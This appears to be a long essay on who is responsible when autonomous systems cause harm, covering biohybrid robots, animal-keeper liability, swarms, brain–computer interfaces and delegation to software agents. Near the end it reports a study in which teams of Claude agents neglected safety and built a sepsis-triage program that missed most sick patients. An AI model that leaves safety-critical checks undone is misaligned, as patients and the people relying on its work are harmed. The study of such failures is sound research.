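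These experiments also did not test the situation that worries Danaher. In the stories about shared driving, someone always made a mistake, and no story described a careful company that investigators had cleared. In a better test, researchers would tell people about the removal man and the mirror, explain that everyone had taken proper care, and ask whether anybody should still go to prison or lose their job. They could also ask whether it would be enough to compensate his widow or order the software corrected.

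When a human shares the driving, people may not feel a retribution gap, because they already have someone to blame. In Beckers and colleagues' study, participants blamed the driver heavily even though they recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash. This supports Danaher's worry about scapegoats better than his prediction that people will find nobody to punish.

#### Blaming something that cannot suffer

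The retribution gap might close if people could satisfy their anger by punishing robots, as Basil Fawlty does when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the comedy *Fawlty Towers*. Danaher thinks they would be fooling themselves and that companies could exploit this. He cites experiments in which people held a robot more responsible when it had more autonomy or looked more human, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame could therefore give its robots a face and hide their reasoning, which would make accidents harder to investigate.

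Ruth can be furious with the robot and still sue its manufacturer. But publicly punishing the robot might satisfy people so much that they stop asking who approved it for use. A city could crush the robot in front of cameras while hundreds of others with the same software keep cutting the same corner.

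## Robots with living parts

The delivery robots that run the same software as the one that hit Ruth all cut the corner in the same way, so an engineer who finds the fault in one has found it in all of them. Biohybrid robots, which engineers build partly from living cells, tissue or whole animals, may not share faults in this way. Muscle cells and cockroaches do things that no engineer programmed, and no two behave quite alike. Most biohybrid robots have never left a laboratory, so the harm they might do outside one is still hypothetical.

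### Muscle on a scaffold

Engineers build muscle-driven robots by growing muscle cells on a soft scaffold, which bends when the muscle contracts. Heart muscle cells contract without an outside signal, as *Computational modelling reveals advantages of ventricular over atrial cardiomyocytes* (2026) explains, so a robot that runs on them can move by itself. Skeletal muscle, the kind that moves limbs, is easier to control from outside, according to *Bioprinting-Enabled Customization of Biohybrid Actuators*.

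*Wireless bioelectronic control architectures for biohybrid robotic systems* (Tetsuka and Hirano, 2026) describes several ways to send signals to muscle. Electrodes can stimulate it directly, light can activate cells genetically modified to respond to it, or the signal can go to nerve cells that then activate the muscle. The engineer sets the position of the electrodes or lights and the strength and frequency of the pulses. But the strength of the signal that reaches the muscle also depends on the surrounding fluid and the distance from the transmitter, and the muscle needs time to relax between contractions. Most of these systems are "open-loop", meaning they send signals without checking what the muscle did. Those that stimulate muscle electrically usually remain stable for days or weeks.

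In *Co-optimized volumetric muscle design for large dynamic deformations in versatile biohybrid robots*, Balciunaite, Michelis and colleagues (2026) used simulated evolution to find a good arrangement of muscle and scaffold, then grew mouse muscle cells on scaffolds 15 mm long. About 85% of the resulting actuators worked, and each one repeated its own contraction to within about 6%. But five actuators of the same design had ranges of motion from 0.5 mm to 6.6 mm, a thirteenfold difference. The new design moved up to eleven times as far as earlier designs with a similar amount of muscle, so the variation between copies was about as large as the improvement. An engineer who has watched one of these actuators can predict its next contraction fairly well, but cannot tell from the design how far a new one will move.

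### Xenobots

Xenobots are robots made from frog cells. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues made the first ones by having a computer generate designs in simulation and then building the best of them from frog tissue (*A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, 2020). Many later xenobots swim with cilia, the tiny beating hairs on the skin of frog embryos. Engineers choose a xenobot's tissues and shape, but usually send it no commands after that. It moves until it has used up the yolk in its cells, which takes about ten days. How well engineers control it therefore depends on whether it moves as they designed it to.

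The people who make xenobots disagree about how predictable they are. *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023) presents the separate views of four researchers. Blackiston, who built the xenobots, says they behave predictably, like windup toys. Kriegman adds that when a xenobot seems to turn back and examine an object, it may only have tipped into a new position, since a bundle of blind motors would do the same. Levin calls living cells "agential materials", with tendencies of their own, and thinks engineers should shape their behaviour through signals and surroundings instead of managing every detail.

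There is evidence for both views. In *AggreBots*, researchers joined tissue with working cilia to tissue whose cilia a mutation had disabled, and the robots' movement depended on how the tissues were arranged, which supports Blackiston's view. But Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, found that 96% of the genes they compared varied more in activity among simple xenobots than among frog embryos of the same age. Unlike the embryos, the xenobots also changed how they moved in response to vibration, which nobody had engineered them to do.

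Adding nerve cells to a living robot seems to weaken engineers' control over it. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) implanted developing nerve cells in balls of frog skin, and no two of the resulting robots grew the same network. Some swam in steady circles, while others traced elaborate loops. A drug that causes seizures simplified the movements of 14 out of 16 robots without nerve cells, but the movements of those with nerve cells could become either simpler or more complex. Fotowat and colleagues built the robots by hand and could not implant exactly the same amount of tissue each time, so better methods might remove some of this variation.

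### Steering an insect

A cyborg insect is a living insect with electrodes in its body and a small electronic backpack. The insect walks and balances by itself, and the engineer only sends signals about where to go. For example, a current in a beetle's left antenna imitates the touch of an obstacle, which prompts the beetle to turn right but does not directly control its movements.

In *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a computer steer five beetles along a winding path. At the better of two settings, 73% of the runs succeeded. Individual beetles' success rates ranged from about 62% to 94%, partly because human error cut seven runs short.

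In the most serious failures, the computer's corrections made the beetles harder to control. Insects stop responding to repeated signals, which biologists call habituation. When a beetle strayed further from the path, the computer stimulated it at a higher frequency, which made its response fade faster. The computer sent about 13 signals in a row to the same antenna in the worst failures, compared with about four in successful runs. Some beetles then kept moving towards the stimulated side, perhaps because insects naturally follow walls with one antenna. *Toward generic control for soft robotic systems* (2025) reports that a controller that stimulated a cockroach only when necessary slowed habituation but did not prevent it.

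Larger animals are not reliably easier to steer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal*, list success rates from about 41% to 100% for steering rats by stimulating different brain regions, though the experiments used different tasks. They say consistent results are hard to achieve even with the same animal.

An insect that moves at the wrong moment could also hurt someone. In *Paraborg*, Le, Phan and colleagues (2026) put a spring-loaded drug injector on large cockroaches, hoping the insects could one day treat people trapped under rubble. Human operators steered the insects into launching range in all 25 trials, and 18 injections into a silicone target succeeded. Five failed because the injector was launched from too far away and bounced off. In the other two, the cockroach turned after the operator triggered the launch, and the injector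 hit a wall.

The trigger heats a wire for about 3.5 seconds until it cuts a fishing line, which gives the cockroach time to turn. Le and colleagues want trained medical staff to make the final decision to inject. The staff would then control whether the needle is launched, but not where it is pointing when it leaves the tube. If it hit a patient in the eye, it would be unfair to blame an operator who had aimed properly. The designers would have much less excuse, since their own trials had shown that cockroaches sometimes turn. The designers already propose having the insect touch the patient before the launch, or using a patch that it presses onto the skin.

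Operators can sometimes regain control of an insect by stimulating it more strongly. Whether they should depends partly on whether insects can feel pain, which scientists still debate. If insects can, it may be wrong to routinely stop a cockroach this way. A company could not then count stronger stimulation as part of its normal control, and would need another safeguard, such as a barrier.

### What counts as a defect

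Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, point out that biology has no quantitative law for predicting how living cells behave and interact. Physicists, by contrast, can calculate the force between two electric charges from their size and the distance between them. Engineers who build robots with living cells have to rely on experiment and intuition, and two robots made by identical processes may differ.

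Ordinary products vary too, but usually within limits the manufacturer can state in advance. A manufacturer might specify a metal shaft 10 mm thick, give or take 0.01 mm. A 10.5 mm shaft would then have a manufacturing defect because it departs from the intended design.

Suppose a company sells muscle-driven pumps that deliver a drug, and the pumps vary as much as the five actuators did. One patient becomes ill because her pump barely moves. If the specification describes only the process (these cells, this scaffold, two weeks of growth), her pump meets it and has no manufacturing defect. If the specification promises 6 mm of movement, her pump is defective, but many of the others may be too. The company could promise "between 0.5 and 7 mm", which every pump would meet, but that range is too wide to be useful to her doctor.

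Some defects would still be easy to recognise. In a simulation by Balciunaite and colleagues, an actuator moved 2.44 mm when its muscle was fully attached to the scaffold, but 1.46 mm when it was attached only at the ends. If an inspector found muscle peeling off a pump, that would be an ordinary manufacturing defect. A pump that looks perfect but barely moves, for reasons nobody can identify, is a more difficult case.

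The company could measure every pump and sell only those that move far enough, much as timber merchants grade boards individually because their strength varies. The measurement would be informative because each actuator repeats its own movement closely. But living muscle changes much faster than a dry board, so the grade would need an expiry date, perhaps only a few days away.

The lack of a predictive law limits what a manufacturer can promise about a robot it has not tested, but does not excuse it from testing. The patient may not need to prove that the robot departed from its design, because under the new European directive, whether a product is defective depends on the safety people are entitled to expect.

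### Jonas and boundary ethics

Mestre and colleagues imagine devices driven by invertebrate muscle that remove microplastics from the sea. The devices eventually break down, but sea creatures may eat them first. Suppose a nearby oyster farmer has to destroy her harvest because the oysters have taken in pieces of the devices. She wants to know who is responsible and who will pay.

Mestre and colleagues apply Hans Jonas's ethics of responsibility, among other theories, to biohybrid robots. Jonas was a German philosopher who worried that modern technology could get out of control. On their reading, he thinks it is right to promote the conservation of nature and the interests of future generations. He also asks whether a technology meets a need that existed before the technology did. Artificial arms with living muscle would meet such a need for people who have lost an arm, but not for rich people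 who just want stronger arms.

These are good questions to ask before releasing the devices, but they do not help the farmer decide whether to go to the biologists who supplied the muscle, the company that built the devices or the authority that allowed their release. In his 1979 book, Jonas distinguished accountability for past deeds from responsibility for what is in one's care, and concentrated on the second, using a parent's care for a child as his model. Mestre and colleagues call for clear accountability mechanisms for harm, but do not say who should be accountable.

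In a 2026 chapter, Mestre and Astakhov propose "boundary ethics". A summary on the website Biohybrid Futures describes it as a flexible framework in which people from different disciplines negotiate ethical responsibility. The framework also emphasises care, ecological awareness and degrees of moral consideration for different beings. It uses the sociological idea of a boundary object, which different groups can use together without agreeing on exactly what it is.

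Negotiation could help the farmer if it happened before the release and produced a written agreement about who would monitor the devices and who would pay for damage. But people can negotiate responsibility at length without anyone accepting it, and the farmer might not be invited. Unlike Britain's register for self-driving cars, boundary ethics, as summarised there, does not name anyone who must answer if the negotiation fails.

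### The keeper of an animal

The law on animals comes much closer to answering the farmer's question. German courts explain that pet keepers are strictly liable because animals act independently and unpredictably, so the person who chooses to keep one should pay for the harm it does. Matthias reasoned almost the other way, treating a machine's unpredictability as an excuse for its maker.

In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, strictly liable for the damage it does. For other species, the victim must show that the animal was likely to cause that kind of damage, or that any such damage was likely to be severe. That likelihood must be due to a characteristic that is unusual for the species or appears only in particular circumstances, and the keeper must have known about the characteristic.

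In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses panicked one night for an unknown reason, broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car and badly injured the driver. The keepers had fenced the field adequately, but the House of Lords still held them liable, by three votes to two, because the keepers knew that horses behave this way when they panic. Liability did not require them to have foreseen that these horses would panic that night.

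#### Where the comparison works

The comparison suits cyborg insects quite well, because people can study the habits of cockroaches and a company that uses one can keep it in a box. If the cockroach turned suddenly and injured someone, that person could point out that the company knew cockroaches do this.

German courts do not apply the keeper's strict liability when an animal was following a person's directions. If an operator steered a cockroach into a patient's wound, the patient would therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence, whereas the keeper would be strictly liable if the cockroach turned there by itself. A record of the steering signals would help a court decide which had happened.

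Xenobots in a laboratory can also be contained, and a dish holds them better than a fence holds a horse. In Blackiston and colleagues, Levin says that xenobots live only in very specific environments and break down quickly. Kriegman notes that they can survive in fresh water without food, so one that escaped into a pond might last for days, but probably not much longer.

#### Where it fails

Release is a harder problem, because a keeper is expected to control an animal mainly by confining it, and a company that puts thousands of devices in the sea gives up that control on purpose. Under the English Act, the company would not escape liability just by releasing them, because the last keeper remains a keeper until somebody else becomes one. But if several companies had released similar devices, the oyster farmer would have to show whose devices had ruined her harvest. A harmless genetic marker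 in each company's cells could help her do this.

Growth also makes living robots hard to predict. Nobody knows in advance what network the nerve cells in a ball of frog skin will form, whereas a foal can be expected to grow into a horse. Some xenobots can also push loose frog cells together into new clumps that move. Blackiston says this process is fragile and needs careful preparation, so it is unlikely to happen by accident in a pond. If engineers made it more robust, lawmakers would have to decide who was the keeper of the new clumps.

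The most serious problem is the lack of any record of how the species normally behaves. The English Act requires courts to consider what is normal for a species, which people know for horses from centuries of experience. Experience with frogs is a poor guide to xenobots, which responded to vibration when embryos of the same age did not. The first person harmed by a new kind of behaviour might lose their case because the keeper could not have known about it. A court might also doubt that a ball of skin cells is an animal.

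A legislature could solve this by keeping strict liability and dropping the species test. It could treat every new kind of living robot as a dangerous species until its makers had built up a good record of how it behaves. This would be a small burden for a laboratory that kept its xenobots in a dish and a much larger one for a company that wanted to release thousands into the sea. But that company would also be taking a risk nobody yet knows how to estimate.

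## Swarms, brain–computer interfaces and teams of software agents

The law can hold one person responsible for an unpredictable horse because one person keeps it. Finding one responsible person is harder when a swarm of drones turns together, when a brain–computer interface finishes a movement that a paralysed user began, or when one software agent passes a task to another. In each case, several people and machines contribute to the outcome, and none of them controls all of it.

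### How a swarm moves

A swarm is many simple robots whose joint behaviour arises from local rules, with no central controller. Drones will fly as a flock if each one keeps at least two metres from its nearest neighbour, matches the speed and direction of the drones around it, and drifts towards the middle of them. If a drone at the edge swerves to avoid a bird, its neighbours copy the turn, then their neighbours do, and the whole flock may end up over a crowded road even though nobody ordered the turn and no drone malfunctioned.

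The engineers who wrote the rules still have control by design. They can simulate the flock thousands of times to see how often it strays, and they can add a rule that no drone may cross the road, whatever its neighbours do.

An operator usually controls a swarm as a whole rather than each robot in it. Steering each robot becomes too demanding as a swarm grows, according to *Fluidic Body* (2026), so operators mostly give the swarm a place to reach or a shape to hold. They can also broadcast a command to every robot, select a subgroup, adjust a setting or steer a few leaders that the others follow (*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, 2026). *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes less direct methods, such as changing the distance between robots or marking areas for them to avoid.

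In field exercises for an American military research programme, a single commander deployed 100 robots of different kinds and completed the missions, according to *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). Oregon State University reports that commanders chose a "play" and made small adjustments to it, as a quarterback does. But their estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. An overloaded commander may finish the mission without noticing that one robot has entered the wrong building.

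These methods work only while the robots can receive commands. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) describes a test in which one American soldier supervised three drones as they attacked separate targets with live warheads. Each drone would have continued its task even if it had lost contact with him. The only human control would then have been the choices people had already made about targets, software and limits.

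### Three robots and a crate

Three warehouse robots stand behind a heavy crate at the edge of a loading dock. If any two of them push, the crate falls. All three push, and it injures a worker below. If any one robot had not pushed, the crate would still have fallen, because the other two were enough. So no robot is responsible under a test that requires the fall to have depended on that robot's push.

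| Robots that push | Does the crate fall? | Robots that could have prevented it by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | No | – |
| Two | Yes | Both of those that pushed |
| Three | Yes | None |

The test gives an odd result. If two robots push, either one could have prevented the injury, but if a third joins in, no single robot could have.

Some lawyers use a different test for causes, asking whether an action was a necessary part of some set of actions that together were enough to cause the harm. The first two robots' pushes were enough together, but the second robot's push alone was not, so the first robot's push counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two. Under this test, all three pushes are causes, while under the simpler test none are, so the apparent gap comes partly from the choice of test.

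Robots cannot deserve blame anyway. If one company programmed all three, its engineers could have prevented the accident by making the robots stop near an edge, so the puzzle hardly matters. It matters more if three companies each own one robot and each can truthfully say that the crate would have fallen even without its robot.

### Who could have closed the gap?

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible for a bad outcome only if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. If the robots choose at the same moment, none of them can do that, even when only two push.

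Making agents choose in a known order can help, because later agents know what earlier ones have done, but it does not always work. In many American states, a prisoner facing execution receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose both refuse, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The board, which chose first, could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might still have refused. The governor could not save him once the board had refused.

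Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, suggest also asking who could have prevented the gap itself. The board could have, because if it had supported clemency, the governor would have had the power to save the prisoner and would have been responsible for refusing. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. A more ordinary example is a conference chair who never assigns anyone to review a paper. No reviewer is at fault for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that gap.

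The same method works for the crate. Suppose the robots choose in the order A, B, C, and all of them push. C could not have prevented the fall, because A and B had already pushed. B could not have guaranteed safety, since C might still have pushed, and neither could A, since B and C might both have pushed. But if A had held back, either B or C could then have prevented the fall by also holding back. If B had held back after A pushed, the outcome would have depended on C alone. A and B therefore both have second-order responsibility.

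Jiang and Naumov prove that if a fixed number of agents each act once, in order, somebody is always responsible at some level, and that level never needs to be higher than the number of agents. This result is useful for designing procedures, though the connection to blame weakens at higher levels. They also show that no efficient method can check every such procedure for gaps in responsibility unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists do not expect.

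Closing every gap directly may also concentrate power. Jiang and Naumov cite a result by Naumov and Tao about a broad class of group decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far. These decisions have no gaps only if, on every path, some agent at some step can settle the outcome either way. Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, reach a more pessimistic result. They ask whether it is possible to divide responsibility among individual people and machines while meeting four requirements:

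- Only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee that kind of outcome.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 100%.

Tibebu and Shemtaga score a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score of any machine in a loop of people and machines that influence one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the loop, and that nobody in it can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has n members, their shares of responsibility add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 100% whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

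For a doctor and two programs, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 90%, and nobody can receive the remaining 10%. A larger loop has a higher threshold because more members can take a share.

#### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

The theorem applies only if people and machines form a feedback loop, so it does not cover a swarm that flies without any human response. It also assumes that each machine's behaviour depends partly on human wishes and partly on private information, that the loop settles into a single stable pattern, and that its connections stay fixed.

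Feedback loops are common. For example, a doctor may act on a program's advice and then enter results that change its next recommendation. The assumptions that a system will settle down and that its set of agents will stay fixed are less secure. Trading programs can amplify each other's moves, and a software agent may recruit new agents halfway through a task.

Nobody has shown that a deployed system exceeds the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested two invented examples: a hospital, which scores 0.175, and a trading firm, which scores 0.621, just under the limit for a loop of three. The firm exceeds that limit only when they raise its machines' autonomy. They also tested 3,000 random simulated systems, but acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

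The foresight requirement is a more basic problem. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at someone, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the requirement caps his share of the responsibility at one sixth. Nobody else has a share, so the requirements conflict even though no machine is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument that a fair division exists below the threshold assumes that the contributors' foresight adds up to at least 100%, which is false here. Most people would reject the cap, since a man who takes such a risk deserves all the blame.

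Requiring shares to add up to 100% also suits compensation better than blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

### Decoding a movement

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands. To control a robotic arm, a paralysed user might first imagine a series of movements while electrodes record their brain activity. A program called a decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which movements, then uses each new pattern to estimate which movement the user wants.

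A brain–computer interface's estimate of what its user intends is sometimes wrong, because the signals are noisy and change from day to day. In 2024, American researchers reported an interface that turned a man's attempts to speak into text with about 97.5% of the words correct. If the errors were independent, about 22% of ten-word sentences would still contain at least one. A wrong word on a screen is easy to correct, but an arm controlled by the interface may hit someone before the user can correct the error.

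A decoder can miss a movement the user wanted or start one the user did not. Engineers can make unwanted movements rarer by requiring a stronger signal, but the decoder will then miss more real commands. A decoder that checks ten times a second whether a resting user wants to move, and is right 99.99% of the time, will still start an unwanted movement about every 17 minutes. Whoever sets the threshold decides, usually long before any injury occurs, how to balance the two kinds of error.

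#### Shared control

Many movements are too fine for a decoder, so software completes them. The user steers the arm roughly towards an object, and the software estimates which object she wants, adjusts the path and closes the hand.

Suppose Marta, who is paralysed, steers her robotic arm towards a table to get a glass of water, but the software infers that she is reaching for the mug of hot tea beside the glass. The arm lifts the mug and spills the tea on a visitor.

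Marta intended to pick up a drink, but not that one, so her intention does not make her responsible for the scald. If she had wanted to throw the tea at her visitor and the software had helped her aim, she would be fully to blame even if it had supplied most of the movement. We therefore cannot judge how much responsibility she has from the software's share of the movement.

People often imagine shoving an annoying colleague without intending to do it. Their arms don't move, but a brain–computer interface with a decoder trained on imagined movements might register the imagined shove as a command. It would be unfair to blame someone for a passing thought just because a machine acted on it.

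#### A veto and acceptance

Perhaps Marta is responsible because she was supervising the arm and could have stopped it. But if her only stop signal goes through the same decoder as her other commands, it may fail when they do. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues found in 2016 that even people with working limbs could cancel a movement they had begun to prepare only until about a fifth of a second before it started. If Marta watched the hand close around the mug for several seconds and let it continue, she would share responsibility for what followed.

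Marta also accepted the device knowing that it makes mistakes. A driver accepts a similar risk, but can often take a bus instead, while Marta may have no other way to drink without help. Accepting the device gives her a duty to take sensible precautions, such as keeping the arm away from a baby, but doesn't make her responsible for every decoding error. She would have a weaker excuse if the manufacturer had warned her not to use the arm near hot drinks. If it hadn't, the visitor would have more reason to claim against the manufacturer.

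Some interfaces only monitor the brain. Longo describes projects that estimate a drone operator's mental state from brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, and give the swarm more autonomy when the operator seems overloaded. This could help a tired operator. But operators may not know why they have less control, and a system trained on typical brains may misread neurodivergent ones. An organisation that takes control away from operators in this way should not blame them for what the swarm does next, unless they could easily have taken control back.

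### Delegating to software agents

People usually direct a software agent in ordinary language. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the developer also gives the agent standing instructions that limit what it may do for its users.

Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing on a law journal's blog, describes systems in which a main agent divides a request into smaller tasks and delegates them to specialised agents, often from different companies. She argues that the liability rules now under development assume a single agent.

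Suppose Priya asks a software agent to have her late father's flat cleared. It passes the booking to another company's agent, which hires a man with a van but gives him the wrong flat number, so he empties the neighbour's home. Agents can already hire people. Krook describes a website called RentAHuman, where one agent advertised for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

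#### Principals and agents

The law already has rules for people who act through others. A principal who authorises an agent to act on their behalf is normally bound by contracts the agent makes within that authority. The principal can also be bound by an unauthorised contract if their own conduct led the other party to believe that the agent had permission. An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee does in the course of the job, but a customer is less often liable for harm done by an independent contractor.

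The comparison suits contracts quite well. Priya gave her agent permission to book a removal, so she should probably pay the man for his time. It works less well for the neighbour's losses. A human agent who carelessly wrote down the wrong number could be sued personally, and one who appoints a sub-agent is often liable to the principal for the sub-agent's mistakes. Software has no money and owes nobody a legal duty, so the neighbour can only try to claim against Priya, the companies that supplied the software, or the man with the van.

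Priya was not careless if she gave the right address and used the service normally. The companies can more easily prevent the mistake, for example by making the agent confirm the address with her before anyone removes anything. They may dispute which of their agents changed the number, so each company should keep a record of the messages it sent and received.

Responsibility for crimes is more difficult to assign. Criminal law treats a person who unknowingly carries out somebody else's crime as an innocent agent, and the person who arranged it as guilty. If the software devised the crime by itself, there may be no guilty person behind it. Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers when the risk is common knowledge, and separate offences for people who deliberately get round a system's safeguards. The separate offences seem fair, but under strict liability a court could convict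 a worker who had asked sensible questions and received convincing lies. A defence of reasonable care would improve the proposal.

### Diffused responsibility in agent teams

People in a crowd are sometimes less likely to help a stranger because each expects somebody else to do it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software agents working in a team also neglect problems that they would deal with if working alone.

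In one task, agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, of whom 28 had sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of the cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

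Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a standard team of one project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did, a difference of 59 percentage points. With the two weakest models, the differences were only about one and five points.

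A second task was to build a program that recommended news articles. The agents had to limit misinformation while attracting views, and again could not meet both targets. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore does not reliably predict a small gap on another.

#### Naming a safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for everyone. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the standard team, in percentage points, across all five models.

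| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, naming a lead closed the gap on average, though not for every model. On the news task, the lead alone made no clear difference. Combining a lead with the document was the most reliable approach on both tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and on the sepsis task neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Unlike those coders, a lead is the only agent with that responsibility.

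To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had another Claude model read the records of each run. The model noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. When the analysis accounted for these behaviours, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4, and the safety lead's benefit fell from 26 to 6. The benefit of the document hardly changed, so the document probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

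This is good evidence of diffused responsibility on the sepsis task, but not proof. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements, so they can conclude that naming a lead caused the improvement. They only observed the testing and fixing, however, so another factor that accompanied those behaviours may explain the improvement. On the news task, the same behaviours explained just 16% of the single agent's advantage, a share too small to distinguish clearly from chance. In further tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised one model's ethical scores above those of a single agent. All the models came from one company.

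The safety scores also leave out cost. A program that treated every patient would score perfectly on sepsis but spend four times the budget. The lead shifted the team towards catching more patients, but did not find a way to meet both goals.

A software agent can be given the job of safety lead, but nobody could fairly blame it for failing. A hospital that used such a team would still need a person to be accountable for the program. That person should also ask who set two targets that no program could meet and left the software to decide how many patients to miss.
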